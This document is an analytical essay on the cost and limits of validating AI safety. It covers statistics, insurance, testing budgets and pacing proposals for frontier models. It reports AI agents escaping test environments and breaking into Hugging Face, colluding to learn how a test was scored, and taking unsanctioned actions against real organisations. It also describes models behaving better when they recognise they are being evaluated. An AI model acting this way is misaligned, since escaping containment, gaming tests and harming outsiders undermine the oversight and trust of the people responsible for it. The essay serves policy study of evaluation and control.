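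These databases can't show how common a failure is. Twenty reports could come from 2,000 uses or two billion, and a product with no reports may have failures that went unreported because no journalist used it. Robotaxi crash reports are more informative because companies must file them and some publish their mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate.

Aviation has a better system than AI for reporting near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the US regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI companies have no comparable protection, so an honest report could help a competitor or expose the company to a lawsuit.

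### Can insurance reward careful companies?

Insurers share the cost of failures, and could in principle make assurance pay for itself. Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the insurer might charge $140,000 to cover its costs and profit. If $30,000 a year of testing and repairs halved the risk, and the insurer halved the premium to match, the company would save $70,000 on its premium, or $40,000 after paying for the testing and repairs.

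But the insurer has to believe the testing works. If it isn't sure and offers a 5% discount, the company saves only $7,000 and has no financial reason to test. The insurer also gives no discount for testing that protects people who never sue.

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms. W. R. Berkley, an insurance group, has written a broader AI exclusion into some of its policies for directors and professionals. A company's ordinary policy may therefore no longer cover its chatbot.

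Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against poor AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that can pay out if a product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to audits against a standard called AIUC-1. This arrangement could make audits stricter, because an insurer loses money when an auditor misses a fault. Insurers have published too little claims data to show whether it does.

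#### Why insurers lack data

Car insurers can set prices from millions of past claims, but insurers covering AI have very few. Many AI products are new, and companies often settle disputes privately. When an insurer pays for a loss involving AI under an older policy, it may record the loss as an ordinary professional error.

An insurer would need a lot of claims data to learn whether testing reduces claims. Suppose 1% of untested products have a claim each year, and testing cuts this to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need to follow about 4,700 tested and 4,700 untested products for a year. By then many of the products would be running on newer models, and the insurer would have to decide whether the old data still applied.

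Insurers can start with less evidence by setting low payout limits and asking engineers to inspect each product. They can also require safeguards whose effect is easy to calculate, such as the cap on refunds described earlier. An insurer can estimate its possible losses better from a $1,000 daily limit than from a high score on a general benchmark.

### When many products share one model

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI products, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

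Now suppose all 1,000 products use the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $1 billion. It would have to keep far more money in reserve, charge more, or refuse to cover such faults. This is probably one reason insurers like exclusions. Insurers can also limit how many customers depend on one model, but they may not know which model each customer uses.

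A mistake in shared evidence can affect every project that relies on it. If the experts who graded the 30,000 triage cases all overlooked an unusual sign of sepsis, all 100 hospitals would inherit the mistake. Each hospital's 300 local cases would be more likely to reveal it if the hospital used its own experts and checked what later happened to the patients. Pooling the local results could also reveal a problem too rare for any one hospital to detect alone. Together the hospitals would have 30,000 cases, enough to expect about 30 errors at a rate of one in 1,000.

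## Is rigorous validation unaffordable for the most capable AI models?

A fault in a widely used AI model can reach every product built on it, so the companies that develop these models need especially strong evidence of safety. They can also pay more for it than almost anyone else in AI. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which works out to about $4.5 million an hour.

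### What the money could buy

At the earlier price of $31.84 to run an agent once and have an expert grade the result, OpenAI's revenue would cover a lot of testing:

| Claim to support, if no run fails | Runs | Cost | Equivalent OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | $95,500 | About a minute |
| At most one in a million | 3 million | $95.5 million | 21 hours |
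| At most one in a billion | 3 billion | $95.5 billion | 2.4 years |

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so it has no profit to spend on validation. But the $95.5 million cost of testing for one failure in a million is less than 1% of that loss. Developers seldom publish their training costs. If a training run cost a hypothetical $1 billion, this testing would add about a tenth to the cost.

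Finding enough graders would be harder than paying them. At 20 minutes a run, three million runs would take a million hours of expert time, or about 500 people working for a year. To finish in six weeks, the developer would need more than 4,000 people. Model judges could do much of the grading, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

Leading developers can already search many more records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, 160 times as many as the middle row requires. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, and the company's model Claude then reviewed those.

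But no budget is large enough to rule out very rare catastrophes by running tests and counting failures. Suppose a billion people each have ten conversations a week with a model, and society would accept one catastrophe a century. The tolerable rate is then about one in 52 trillion conversations, and showing that the model meets it would take 156 trillion tests without a failure. Even at one cent each, those tests would cost $1.56 trillion, or 39 years of OpenAI's revenue.

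A leading developer can afford to show that harmful failures are rarer than one in a million on tasks it can define and sample, but it can't use the same method to show that a catastrophe is rarer than once a century.

### Why a clean result would prove so little

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Waymo can list the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars drive, but a general-purpose model has no such operational domain. People give it any request they like, in dozens of languages, and connect it to tools its developer has never seen. Customers will also invent new uses after testing, so nobody can draw a representative sample in advance.

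It's also unclear what testers should count. A road death is easy to recognise, and human drivers provide a rate to compare it with. Catastrophes caused by AI have no comparable baseline, and there is no agreement on a tolerable rate. Even lesser failures lack a common definition. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). A failure rate per conversation is also a poor measure when hundreds of copies of a model can work together.

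#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

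Some models also write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure excludes any cases where the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in a cybersecurity exercise, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Better training would make customers safer, but if the models only recognised the test, their conduct in real use may not have improved.

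Suppose a model does harm in one real use in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then do harm in only one test in 10,000. Under the rule of three, a model this dangerous should have at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, but this one has a 74% chance. Testers could compensate by running ten times as many tests, but only if they knew the 90% figure. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

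A model can also behave well on a test but not elsewhere because it was trained on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on it but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. A good score on a test that resembles the training data is therefore weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Audits kept separate from training are better evidence, though they too cover only the settings somebody thought to test.

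### When the tests themselves did harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had warning signs well before the break-in. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let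 the evaluation continue.

OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to conceal what they did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit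 of a narrow task.

One of the four cases happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company didn't find it until August. Muncaster reports that the model had tried eight times to end a task it could not complete, but a fault in the test software kept it running. A working way to stop would probably have prevented the harm.

In a separate incident, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%). This rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect released models. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

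Besides costing money, testing a model with dangerous abilities can injure people who never agreed to take part. If one run in 1,000 harmed an outsider, the three million runs in the table would harm about 3,000 people unless the testers noticed and stopped. The environment that contains the model is therefore a safety-critical system and needs its own validation.

Containment also makes the results harder to interpret. A fully isolated test protects outsiders, but it is less realistic and probably easier for the model to recognise as a test. Connecting the model to real systems would make the test more informative but also more dangerous.

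### Should developers have to prove safety first?

A developer that spends three more months on validation may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Outside testing is vulnerable to the same pressure while it remains voluntary. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, as Muncaster noted. A day later Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR, but voluntary testing still lets a company decide which testers get access.

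This is the main reason for making validation a legal condition for every leading developer. Many of the proposals are called "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objects that nobody knows what the word means in practice, which makes pacing easy to support but much harder to defend as a specific rule.

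#### Safety cases for frontier models

One proposal would require companies to make a safety case for each frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. A safety case is an argument that the model will not do harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, other controls may be strong enough to stop it, or it may be trustworthy even though it could cause one. The 2026 incidents weaken all three arguments. Models that can break into real companies are capable of serious harm, their test environments did not contain them, and good conduct in tests is poor evidence of trustworthiness if the model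 can recognise a test.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A rule requiring such a case would in principle block these models. Westover instead expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to accept weak arguments, so companies would continue as before, but with the auditors' approval.

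Westover also objects that the rule would act too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before the company released it. The rule would also give companies less reason to run revealing tests, since they could lose permission to proceed after a bad result. Westover would still assess risks, but would impose simpler limits in the meantime, such as not using any model for AI research until six months after its creation.

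Even a weak safety case commits a company to claims that outsiders can dispute, which is better than asking them to trust the company. This worked fairly well for Waymo because outsiders could compare its claims with crash records. They have no such record for checking a frontier developer's claims about catastrophes, so the independence of the auditors matters much more.

#### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. Excerpts in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, give more detail:

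- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company and check that its safeguards operate as described.
- The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
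- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

A major strength of this plan is that it covers internal use. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model that it used only internally. A rule requiring validation before release would not have applied to that model, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover it either.

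The plan leaves the hardest question, what risk is unacceptable, to officials who would have no agreed way to measure that risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that these judgements will be disputed. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

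#### Limits on capability or computing

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

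OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p(i) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, and the text has n words, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(i))

A model that gives every correct word (in practice, every correct word fragment) a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is easy to measure and precise, unlike a judgement about catastrophic risk.

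But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how safe it is. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A model could then become much more capable while staying within the limit. Even with a better measure, developers would still need some way to show in a safety case that their safeguards were adequate.

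Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose avoiding that problem by capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. An auditor can check how a company uses its computers without deciding whether its models are safe. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, but think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The cap would allow more time for safety work but wouldn't validate any models.

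### What did a six-week delay gain?

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted more time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei, the company's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

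A delay like this can cost far more than the tests themselves. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year (another invented figure), releasing it six weeks later would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue, or 12 times the cost of three million graded runs.

The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that the delay gained very little time. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of each measure, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to calculate when AI would reach superintelligence:

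| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

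The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime and can use the improved methods when training begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and he stresses that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model.

The 2–3 days also don't measure what Anthropic said it wanted. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it prevented a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. The embedded evaluators' assessment would be better evidence of whether the work succeeded than a forecasting model's output.

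Anthropic has also adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the gap between that and its own 14 also suggests how much delay a company will accept while its rivals are free to continue.

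### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. A $95.5 million testing bill is small for OpenAI but would put most start-ups out of business. A vague standard would also favour companies with many lawyers and good connections. Westover, who wants stricter limits than Amodei, has a similar concern about favouritism.

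The objection is strongest if the rules apply widely. If they cover only companies that train the most capable models, they don't apply to a start-up that builds a product on another company's model. A waiting period might even help smaller rivals, because it slows the leading company most. But a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still face costs that today's leaders never paid as they grew.

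Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this problem harder. Perrigo reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that signed a letter in July urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. These models let small developers and researchers work without permission from a large company. But people can sometimes remove the safeguards, and once the files are public, the developer can't withdraw them. This makes staged release and rollback much less useful, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of safety before release.

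#### Could society prepare for failures instead?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience has a major advantage over validation because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a model will do. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is protected whether the attack came from a tested model, a stolen one or a criminal. Because a clean test result can prove so little about a frontier model, resilience would be worth funding even if Amodei's plan became law.

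The reply is that some harms are too large or too fast to absorb, and that preparation takes time. Hospitals, for example, cannot replace their computer systems in the few months between one model and the next. Slowing development would give them more time, so slowing development and preparing for harms are less opposed than they may seem.

#### Are voluntary measures enough?

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is a strong argument against relying on promises, since a company can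 withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Amodei replies that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to follow its example. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so copying it would not be enough. Amodei also wants binding legislation, and would let US states go further and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the law.

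The remaining dispute is about how much a national law could achieve. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that, in the meantime, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would limit how much a domestic law reduced America's lead, but Chinese developers could still release models without the evidence the law demanded.
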